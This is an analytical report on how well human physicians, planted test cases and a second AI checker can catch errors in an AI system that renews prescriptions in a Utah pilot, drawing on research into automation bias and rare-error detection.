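The pilot's five-month figures allow a rough version of both calculations. The first physicians wanted more information or agreed with escalating in 258 of every 1,000 requests, and the system had escalated 193 of those, or 75%. If a second physician's approval settles the disputed cases, the share rises to about 90%. Kappa is 0.61 using the first physicians' opinions. A program that approved everything would have agreed with those physicians on 74% of requests, compared with the system's 85%. This suggests that the system distinguishes between requests, and it is better evidence in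 the system's favor than the 97%.

Agreement with physicians does not measure the system's sensitivity to inappropriate renewals. A physician may want a new kidney test for a patient whose medicine turns out to be appropriate. The physicians also gave their opinions after the system had reached its decision.

Utah nevertheless requires a minimum rate of agreement in its pilot with Legion. Physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A program that approved every request could pass both tests if fewer than 1% of requests were inappropriate. Doctronic's 97% agreement rate would fail the first test, but its rate could be lower because it receives more difficult requests.

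### Reviewers who see the answer first

A physician who decides alone has to look for reasons to renew and reasons not to, but one who has already seen the AI's approval may look mainly for an obvious reason to object.

Suppose physicians working without the AI's answer would question 18 of every 100 renewals it approves, but drop half of these objections once they see its approval. They then question nine, and the agreement rate is 91%, the same as in the pilot. Without this influence, the rate would be 82%. If they dropped only a quarter of their objections, a measured rate of 91% would correspond to 88% without the influence. The pilot's data can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the physicians reviewed decisions the system had already made.

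The review process may add to the pressure to agree. When a Doctronic physician accepts the system's approval, the review ends. If the physician asks for more information, a colleague steps in and usually decides that the request was unnecessary. A physician who notices this might reasonably ask less often, which would raise the agreement rate even though the system had not improved.

### Physicians as an imperfect standard

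The State of Utah makes a second argument for the system in slides prepared for the medical board, saying that reviewers agree with it as often as they agree with each other. This is a fairer standard than 100% agreement, since two careful physicians can disagree about the same patient.

The five-month figures support the claim, at least roughly. Take 100 renewals approved by the system. The first physician accepts 91 and questions nine, and the second accepts six of those nine. If the second physician had reviewed all 100 and also accepted 91, the results would have been:

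- both physicians accept 85
- only one of them accepts 12
- neither accepts 3

The two physicians would then agree on 88 renewals, slightly fewer than the 91 on which the first physician agrees with the system.

But nearly all of that agreement is about renewals that neither physician questioned. At least one of them questioned 15 renewals, and they agreed on only three of those. Their kappa would be about 0.27, which is low for a standard meant to determine whether a renewal is safe. Counting only renewals that both accepted would have produced 85% instead of 97% from the same opinions.

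If physicians' judgments are unreliable, measuring agreement with them can understate the system's accuracy as well as overstate it, because correct disagreements count as errors. For example, if the AI escalates a renewal because of a drug interaction that the physician has forgotten, the review records the escalation as overly cautious.

Errors that the system and the physician share are more worrying. According to Fierce Healthcare, physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If both approve a renewal because neither had the test result showing the patient's dangerous potassium level, the case counts as a success in the results.

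### How often people get prescriptions wrong

Patients need the AI system to be at least as safe as the ordinary way of renewing a medicine, and ordinary prescribing has many errors. In the PRACtICe study (Avery et al., 2012), pharmacists examined the records of a random 2% of patients at 15 general practices in England, covering 6,048 prescribed items. They found a prescribing or monitoring error in about 5% of the items, affecting one patient in eight. A panel judged most of the errors minor or moderate, but about one item in 550 had a severe error.

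Later work has found similar problems on a larger scale. In 2015, Stocks and colleagues searched the records of 526 British general practices for specific hazards, such as a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller in a patient with a history of stomach ulcers. About 5% of the patients at risk had received at least one potentially hazardous prescription, and nearly 12% of patients whose medicines called for blood tests had missed a recommended one. Elliott and colleagues estimated in 2021 that England has 237 million medication errors a year, from prescribing to giving the medicine, and that 72% of them have little or no potential for harm.

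The pilot's 3% of doubly rejected approvals and the 5% in PRACtICe measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the AI is safer than a doctor. The English pharmacists searched full medical records for errors, including missing blood tests, while Doctronic's physicians read what the AI had collected. PRACtICe covered new prescriptions as well as repeats, and its most common prescribing error was incomplete information on the prescription, such as a missing instruction. A renewal system that copies an existing prescription would rarely make that mistake.

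The rate of severe errors is a more useful benchmark. At a rate of one in 550, about 18 severe errors would occur in 10,000 renewals. An AI system that made five would be a clear improvement even if physicians often disagreed with it, and one that made 50 would be dangerous even with 97% agreement. But this benchmark comes from another country and a different mix of prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May memorandum compared the pilot with ordinary renewal channels but gave no error rate for any of them.

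### What a better test would involve

A proper test would draw on all the requests in the pilot, including the escalated ones and those that ended before a decision. Two clinicians who don't work for Doctronic would decide each completed request without seeing the AI's answer or each other's. A third would settle their disagreements.

The reviewers should judge each case twice, first with only the information the AI had and then with the full medical record and laboratory results. If they would renew at the first stage but not at the second, the AI lacked information. If they would refuse at the first stage, the AI reasoned badly or overlooked information it had. These two kinds of error need different remedies.

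People who don't know who made each decision would then grade the severity of every false approval, so that renewing an unnecessary antihistamine isn't counted the same as renewing apixaban for a patient with a bleeding ulcer. The results should include the number of severe false approvals and the sensitivity for each group of medicines, with margins of error.

Real requests may include too few bad renewals to measure sensitivity well. Testers could add invented patients with known problems, such as a recent switch to another drug or failing kidneys, and run their records through a copy of the system that can't send prescriptions. This would show whether the system catches those problems, but not how common they are among real patients.

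The same reviewers should also judge a set of renewals from ordinary Utah clinics, which would give the state the human error rate it lacks. They should not be able to tell which decisions came from the AI. In the urgent-care study, the reviewer learned to recognize the AI's notes within a few pairs, so the test should put every decision into the same short form that lists the medicine, the dose, the length of supply and any conditions.

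Obtaining full records will be the hardest part, since patients in the pilot may decline to share them. Those who agree may be healthier or better organized than those who refuse. The reviewers' time is a smaller problem. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every approval, reviewing 600 approvals would take 200 hours, or 20 hours for each of the ten volunteers the state has already recruited.

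The slides for the medical board call the outside work now under way both an evaluation and "third-party validation of reported data". If the volunteers only check that the company counted correctly, they will confirm how often Doctronic's physicians agreed with the system. The volunteers would have to decide the cases again themselves to find out how often those physicians were right.

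## Why clinicians miss the system's errors and what helps

If the volunteers decided the cases again, they might find bad renewals that Doctronic's physicians had accepted. That wouldn't necessarily mean the physicians were careless, because people tend to check a machine less closely over time when it is nearly always right, and its answer can sway even those who look carefully.

### How checking weakens

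Clinicians can miss the system's errors through automation complacency, which means checking automated work less carefully because they trust it. Reliable automation, rare errors, competing tasks and time pressure all encourage it. Suppose a physician has read 200 renewals approved by the AI system and found no serious mistake. The next renewal looks like the others and a patient is waiting on a video call, so she reads it in one minute instead of five. This will turn out fine in nearly every case.

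PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* attributes over-reliance partly to people's preference for options that take the least mental effort and partly to their belief that technology analyzes better than they do. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

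Complacency concerns how well someone checks, while automation bias concerns the decision that follows. If the physician accepts the system's mistaken assessment that a patient's bruises are minor, she makes a commission error. If she overlooks a drug interaction because no warning appeared, she makes an omission error. Weak checking makes both errors more likely, but people who check also make them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice. Psychologists call this "looking but not seeing". Because of it, making reviewers open more screens may not help much.

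Better automation can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Reviewing earlier research, *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, though still less than its reliability warrants. This extra skepticism may not protect anyone. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and a reviewer accepts 95% of its decisions. She is too skeptical on average, but if she can't tell the good decisions from the bad ones, she still accepts 95% of the errors.

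A more reliable system can still be safer overall, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If wrong approvals fall from 100 to 20 in every 10,000 renewals while the share that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 40%, the number they miss falls from 30 to 12. That improvement is much smaller than the fivefold drop in the system's own errors.

### Experiments with right and wrong prescribing advice

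Lyell and colleagues tested automation bias in a task fairly close to renewal. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated electronic system. Each case included one medicine that the patient clearly should not have. An expert rated prescribing that medicine a potentially lethal error in one case, a serious error in five and a significant error in three.

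Each student worked through three cases without decision support, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect alerts. When the alerts were incorrect, the software missed the real error and warned about a safe medicine instead.

| Decision support | Real error missed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

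Students missed 49.1% of the errors on their own, 8.3% when the software caught the error, and 77.8% when it didn't. If the software catches a share q of the errors, the overall miss rate is 8.3q + 77.8(1 − q), which equals the unaided rate when q is about 41%. Software that caught more than that would reduce missed errors, assuming that students trusted it to the same extent.

A physician reviewing Doctronic's approvals is in a worse position, because the AI system escalates any case where it detects a problem, so a bad renewal among the approvals is one that the system missed. The last row of the table is therefore the relevant one. The 78% figure probably doesn't apply to physicians doing this review, because the participants were students with an average age of 24, no patient could be harmed, and the false alarm may have distracted them from the real error.

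But the students also had good reasons to be suspicious. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and the system included a drug reference to check against. Some students overrode correct alerts, giving reasons such as "patient usual dose". That reason is worrying in a renewal program because every request is for a medicine the patient already takes.

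Neither interruptions nor longer cases changed the amount of automation bias. Lyell and colleagues suspected that the longer cases weren't hard enough to make a difference, and that half-finished orders on the screen helped students resume after an interruption. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that busy reviewers are more prone to automation bias.

Practicing doctors are less suggestible, but software advice can still sway them. Goddard tested 26 British general practitioners on 20 prescribing cases each in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), the thesis behind a 2014 paper by Goddard and colleagues. In each case, the doctors chose a prescription, saw the software's advice and then gave a final answer. The advice was right 70% of the time.

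The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of the 520 cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%, or about 27 cases. The 5.2% is a share of all cases, including those in which the advice was right or the doctor was wrong from the start. The advice was wrong in 156 cases, and the doctors had probably answered about half of those correctly at first. If all the harmful switches followed wrong advice, the doctors abandoned roughly one in three of those correct answers.

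Doctors with less clinical experience changed their answers more often, but they didn't make a significantly higher number of harmful switches. With only 26 doctors, the study could easily have missed such a difference.

### Warnings that doctors override

Doctors also often ignore software. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of drug alerts on average. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert, so a high override rate can reflect careless doctors or useless alerts.

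*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and doctors accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides sampled from the doctors who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

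Prescribers handled alerts about kidney function much worse. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, they overrode 78% of 4,120 such alerts over three years, and only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate. If that sample was typical, prescribers overrode more than half of the kidney alerts without good reason. These prescribers had a warning based on kidney function, which a Doctronic reviewer without blood results will not get.

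The same study found that prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who received fewer. The prescribers with more alerts may have developed alert fatigue, the habit of clicking past warnings that appear too often. They may also have had sicker patients whose kidney problems they already knew about.

Alert fatigue and complacency can affect the same physician. She sees many overcautious escalations and learns that they are often unnecessary. She also sees a long run of good approvals and learns that the system is usually right when it doesn't escalate. She will find both lessons hard to unlearn because they are mostly true.

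### Convincing mistakes from language models

A conventional alert is a line or two of text, but a language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The 2025 randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors from such arguments. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

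In one trial, physicians given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given a mix of half sound and half flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because only half of the second group's recommendations were flawed, the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

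Citations may make the problem worse by making clinicians more willing to follow a model whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with 70.8% accuracy without a language model and 82.6% with one. When the model's answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians who had been wrong took correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

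Other kinds of explanation have not helped much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, but visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. A neat rationale beside each Doctronic approval could make a bad renewal look better.

Experience helps clinicians catch an AI system's errors, but even experienced clinicians miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

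One trial in ordinary care found no such influence. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't, and a statistical classifier could barely tell them apart. This is some evidence that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. It doesn't show how they would have responded to a serious mistake, since good advice that matches a doctor's own view wouldn't change the notes either.

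### Errors too rare to expect

How often reviewers expect to find an error affects how they read. Psychologists have studied this mainly with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

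The effect also appears in real medical work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, where they knew it was a study and half the images showed cancer.

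The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were visible to someone who expected to find them.

Two things can go wrong when targets are rare. People stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before calling something a target. Signal detection theory separates this demand for evidence from the ability to tell targets from everything else. It uses the hit rate (the share of targets found) and the false alarm rate, and converts each to a z-score, its position on a normal curve:

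ability: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

strictness: c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

In the laboratory, Evans and colleagues' readers had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. In daily work, those rates were 70% and 20%. Strictness therefore rose from −0.28 to 0.16, while ability fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. These figures are rough because they pool different readers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the main change across earlier studies was in strictness, and that professionals are affected much as novices are.

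It can make sense for a reviewer to be strict even if most of her objections prove wrong. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is harmful, and a warning sign is ten times as common in harmful renewals as in good ones. A renewal with that sign has only about a 1% chance of being harmful. A reviewer who objects every time will be wrong about 99 times out of 100, and may start letting such cases through. For an anticoagulant, however, she should keep objecting, because 1% is well above the illustrative threshold of 0.14% at which a prompt review is worthwhile.

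It is uncertain how much of this applies to reviewing renewals. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time, without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened their definition of it to include milder examples. Reviewing renewals resembles this task in some ways, so physicians who get no feedback might start questioning trivial matters instead of missing serious ones.

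Feedback seems to determine whether people become more or less willing to call something a problem. When they learn after every case that nothing was wrong, they usually become less willing. The same may happen to Doctronic's physicians, because a colleague can overrule an unnecessary objection, but they may never hear about a harmful renewal they accepted.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Reviewers must be able to judge a renewal without the AI, and that ability may fade if they seldom practice it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed a study by Budzyń and colleagues on whether regular AI use affects doctors' performance when the AI is off.

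Four Polish centers began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before then with 648 done without it afterward, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

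That is a large decline for a few months, but the study was observational, so the patients or the workload could have changed in ways the analysis didn't capture. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention without the AI's prompts, which might be easier to reverse.

Prescribing depends less on visual skill and more on knowledge of drugs and patients, so Utah can't use the figure alone to predict how fast its reviewers' skills will decline. The plan offers some protection because physicians will still decide escalated cases, but those who only audit approvals will get less practice. Having every reviewer decide some of the escalated cases and order tests when necessary would be an easy precaution.

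### How well the evidence fits renewal review

In most of these experiments, clinicians received advice and then made the decision themselves. Doctronic's physicians check decisions that a system has already made, and from the second phase on they would do so after the prescription has gone out. These differences could affect how many errors reviewers miss.

| In most of the experiments | In renewal review | Likely effect on missed errors |
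|---|---|---|
| A quarter to half of the advice is wrong | Serious errors are much rarer | More misses |
| The clinician works out a diagnosis or prescription | The physician only has to check one decision | Fewer misses, if she uses the time |
| The case contains the evidence needed | Laboratory results may be missing | More misses |
| Nothing has happened yet | From phase two, the patient may have the medicine | Unclear |

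Few studies have examined the last difference directly. A retrospective reviewer has no patient waiting, which could let her think more carefully. But objecting means phoning a patient and undoing a renewal, so she may want to be surer before she does.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, first considered having its AI comment when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the comments earlier. A Doctronic reviewer may feel less embarrassed about reversing a renewal because she didn't make the original decision, but the patient will still have heard that the renewal went through.

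A more basic objection to human review is that if an AI system decides well by itself, a physician may add little or even overrule good decisions. *AI Consilium* describes trials by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and physicians who used it for treatment decisions didn't automatically do better than the model alone. The objection is fair when both have the same information, but much weaker when the physician can phone the patient's clinic or order a potassium test.

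### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most obvious remedy is to hide the system's approval until the physician has decided whether to renew, ask for more information or refuse. She would base her decision on the dispensing record and the patient's original answers, because an AI-written summary of those answers could leave out a symptom such as bruising.

People who decide before seeing advice can still be misled by it. The doctors in Goddard's study had already chosen a prescription, and many still changed their minds after receiving wrong advice. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This result supports using AI in either order, but doesn't show that hiding its answer until the doctor has decided is safer.

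The advantage is that the physician's first answer stays on record. If a physician asks for a kidney test but drops the request after seeing the AI's approval, the company could send the case to someone else. Over time, the records would show how often the AI changes physicians' minds, which the pilot's agreement figure can't.

If every case in the pile is an approval, reviewers will know the system's decision even when it is hidden, so the pile should also contain escalated cases. The extra work is modest. If deciding blind adds three minutes per case, checking 600 approvals this way would take another 30 hours.

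### Planting known errors

Nobody can tell from the errors reviewers find how many they miss. One solution is to add invented cases with known errors to their normal work and count how many of those errors they catch. Evans and colleagues showed that this is practical in a hospital, where no radiologist reported recognizing a planted case during daily work. They suggested using the method for routine quality checks.

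Airports already do this with screening software that projects fake images of guns or explosives into scans of real bags and tells screeners an image was fake as soon as they detect it. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), authorities use the software to train staff and monitor their performance.

Planted errors are particularly useful when real errors are rare. If one renewal in 1,000 is harmful, physicians have to read about 50,000 renewals to encounter 50 harmful ones. If five in every 500 are planted errors, they encounter 50 planted errors after reading 5,000. If they catch 35 of those, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%, which is imprecise but far better than assuming a rate.

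Planting errors for reviewers to find might also help them detect real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added extra Ts and gave feedback. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Reviewers who practice on planted drug interactions may therefore get no better at noticing an overdue kidney test.

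The wider evidence is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets. Only bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback worked, but these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

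There is therefore a strong argument for planting test cases to measure how often physicians miss the system's errors, and a weaker one for planting them to help physicians catch more. Utah's planted cases should include a patient on apixaban with bruises, a patient who has switched drugs, and a heart failure patient with no recent blood test. The software must block prescriptions for these cases from reaching a pharmacy, and the company should tell physicians in advance that such cases exist.

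Double reading could also help, though Becker and colleagues describe conflicting results. In the pilot, it would have to include a random share of the renewals that the first physician accepts, which currently get no second opinion.

### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

The Penda study gives the most encouraging evidence that decision support can reduce errors in practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could ignore. A red alert interrupted the visit until the clinician acknowledged it, but left the decision to them.

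The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with about half of the clinicians randomly assigned to use AI Consult. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing who had used it. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and employed several of the researchers.

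In the first month after the software was installed, the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4% and could have been chance. Clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where clinicians couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, though the clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved little.

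Penda also had to tune the alerts. Early versions interrupted clinicians when a patient's history lacked details that the clinics didn't routinely collect. Raising the threshold for alerts reduced these interruptions and left clinicians more attention for serious warnings. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* notes that there is little firm evidence on the best number of alerts, so Doctronic would have to find the right number by testing.

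A green mark was not a guarantee. The physician raters found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green mark for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red one. The ranking was informative, but a clinician who trusted every green mark would have missed a great many errors. (The raters often disagreed with each other, so these percentages are approximate.)

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of whether the tool helped patients. The trial followed more than 9,000 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients treated with the tool and 2.0% of those treated without it. After adjustment, the result favored the tool, but the difference was not statistically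 significant.

Clinicians in the trial also often rejected good advice. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 outputs behind red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. The researchers had added no incentives to follow the tool, which may partly explain why the results differed from those of the earlier study.

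At Penda, the clinician examines the patient and decides, and the software looks for mistakes, which is the reverse of Utah's arrangement. Unlike a person watching a reliable system, software doesn't get tired of checking. Some of Penda's methods could still help Doctronic's reviewers. Doctronic could rank approvals by risk and put a new symptom or a missing kidney test at the top of the page, where the physician would have to respond to it.

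### Reasons, warnings and workload limits

Clinicians who must give a reason for each decision can easily give a bad one. The students in Lyell's study had to justify overriding an alert, and they still overrode some correct alerts, reasoning that the patient usually took the medicine. A menu of standard reasons would be even easier to click through.

A request for a specific fact would be harder to satisfy without looking. For example, the physician could be required to enter the date and result of the latest kidney test before accepting an apixaban renewal. If there is no test, the blank field would make that visible. None of these studies tested such a rule for renewals, and the research on "looking but not seeing" suggests that some physicians would enter a poor result and approve the renewal anyway.

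Warnings and training have had mixed results. Lyell and colleagues found little benefit in earlier studies that trained people about automation bias, exposed them to failures or prompted them to verify. The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training and still followed flawed advice. In the more recent experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings reduced people's tendency to adopt an AI's bias, but the participants were not medical experts. A warning is easy to give, so Doctronic should give one, but it can't replace checks on how reviewers perform.

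The argument for limiting workload is stronger than the evidence for any particular limit. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time limits among the causes of automation bias. But interruptions had no effect in Lyell's experiment, and Goddard had to drop a planned test of time pressure because too few doctors took part. None of these studies shows how many renewals a physician can safely review in an hour.

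The company could plant errors in the cases physicians review to help set a limit on cases per hour. If physicians catch 80% of the planted errors at ten cases an hour and 50% at thirty, the limit should be below thirty. The company should also avoid paying reviewers by the case, since that would reward the fastest reading.

### A second AI model as checker

In the third phase, physicians will read only a 5–10% sample of renewals, but a second AI model could read all of them. The model could compare the patient's answers with the approval and send suspicious cases to a physician before the prescription goes out. Doctronic has proposed a second model, and the evidence that models can find clinical errors is fairly good.

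In the Penda study, the researchers also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. The models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other on whether a record contained an error in the patient's history. Agreement was low in both cases, with a kappa of about 0.3, so the models' slightly higher agreement is a modest achievement.

The models also found a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians did: 19–22% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who used it, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. Inconsistent physician ratings could have hidden part of a real benefit. But the tool ran on a model from the same company as the rating models, and its advice may have led clinicians to write notes that a related model would rate higher. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026)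 warns that models may favor their own outputs and recommends testing them against physicians before relying on their scores.

A second model is less useful as a check when it lacks the same information as the first. Suppose 10,000 renewals include ten harmful errors, and the second model catches 80% of the errors that are visible in the record. If all ten are visible, two remain. If five result from missing laboratory values, the second model catches four of the other five, and six remain. Adding a third model with the same information would still leave at least the five errors caused by missing laboratory values.

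The two models may also make the same mistakes about information available to them, particularly if they come from one developer or work from the same instructions. A checker from another company would probably be more independent, though models trained on similar medical texts could still make the same error about a drug. The checker should read the original interview without seeing the first model's conclusion, for the same reason a physician should. Access to health records, when the patient agrees, would help even more.

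Doctronic could test the two models with the same planted errors it gives physicians. The test should measure how many of the first model's mistakes the second catches, not how often they agree. Physicians should also keep reading a random share of the renewals that both models approve. Otherwise a mistake common to both models could continue for months without any physician seeing an example.

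## How errors would be found after the medicine is dispensed

An error that gets past the AI system and everyone who checks it reaches the patient. For anyone to learn from it, someone has to notice that the patient is worse off, connect this to the medicine, connect the medicine to Doctronic's renewal, and tell the company or the state. The pilot provides ways to report an error but does little to make the first three steps happen.

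### One renewal, followed forward

Suppose a 71-year-old man takes lisinopril and spironolactone because other drugs didn't control his blood pressure. Eighteen months ago his estimated filtration rate, the usual measure of kidney function, was 55. It has since fallen to 28, but nobody has tested it. Doctors generally avoid spironolactone for blood pressure when the rate is below 30, because both of his drugs make the body retain potassium and weak kidneys can't get rid of the excess. He feels fine. In the interview he says he remembers having a blood test, and the system renews his spironolactone for another 90 days.

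Assume that his medicine has reached the second phase, so the prescription goes out first, and that the physician who reads the case later accepts it too. (The state has changed the rule for reaching that phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group instead of 250 overall. This settles the conflict between published accounts in favor of the stricter version.)

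The pharmacist sees the renewal first, labeled as AI-generated, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician before handing over the tablets. Pharmacy software will probably warn about taking the two drugs together, but the patient has taken both for years and earlier pharmacists have dismissed the same warning. Community pharmacists usually can't see kidney results, so to catch the error this one would have to ask the patient when he last had a blood test and doubt his answer.

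Pharmacists stop some bad prescriptions. Rupp and colleagues found in 1992 that American community pharmacists intervened on 623 of 33,011 new prescriptions, or 1.9%, and an expert panel thought 28% of those could have harmed the patient. Hawksworth and colleagues reported in 1999 that 14 pharmacists in Britain intervened on 1,503 of about 201,000 items, or 0.75%. Neither figure includes the errors the pharmacists missed. The PRACtICe study found errors in about 5% of items in English general practice, so pharmacists intervening on 0.75% would catch about one error in seven, even if every intervention concerned a real error. This is a rough estimate, because the two British studies are more than a decade apart and counted different things. Errors that only a blood test would reveal are probably among the hardest for a pharmacist to catch.

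The patient is the next person who could notice the error, but at first he has no symptoms to report. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that as many as nine in ten American adults with chronic kidney disease don't know they have it. Months later the patient may feel tired or weak, but he could easily blame that on being 71.

His regular doctor might order a blood test at the next visit, find high potassium and stop the spironolactone, but may well assume that someone at the clinic renewed the drug. The signed agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic doesn't require the company to tell the original prescriber about a renewal. It also exempts the AI system from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them.

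The renewal may also delay the doctor in finding the error. Clinics often use renewal requests to check whether a blood test is overdue. If it is, the nurse won't renew a 90-day supply until the patient has had the test. If Doctronic renews the prescription, the clinic never gets the request. The pilot requires a visit after a limited number of renewals, and the clinician could catch the error then if they order the test.

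If nobody does, he may end up in an emergency department with an abnormal heart rhythm. A routine blood test would show his potassium level within about an hour. The staff would treat him, stop the drug and record the diagnosis. They would have little reason to ask who renewed the prescription, since the emergency is the same whoever renewed it.

Doctronic has the interview and the log of the decision, but it wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong, because it would see only that the patient hadn't come back.

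### What the company has to report

The agreement requires Doctronic to report any user complaint it receives and any adverse health outcome from an AI renewal that it becomes aware of. Its monthly reports must cover complaints, decisions and physicians' observations, and include anonymized excerpts from a random sample of cases. A final report, due within 30 days of the agreement's end, must describe any incidents of harm and any lawsuits.

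The duty depends on what the company knows, and the agreement gives it no specific task that would produce that knowledge. The agreement does require an effective plan to monitor known and unknown risks, and the third phase includes an annual review of clinical outcomes. But Doctronic's proposal doesn't specify where data on those outcomes would come from. The only patient contact it schedules after a renewal is a satisfaction survey in the third phase, which includes whether patients would recommend the service. The survey could miss a case like that of the man with the failing kidneys, who might still be satisfied with the service.

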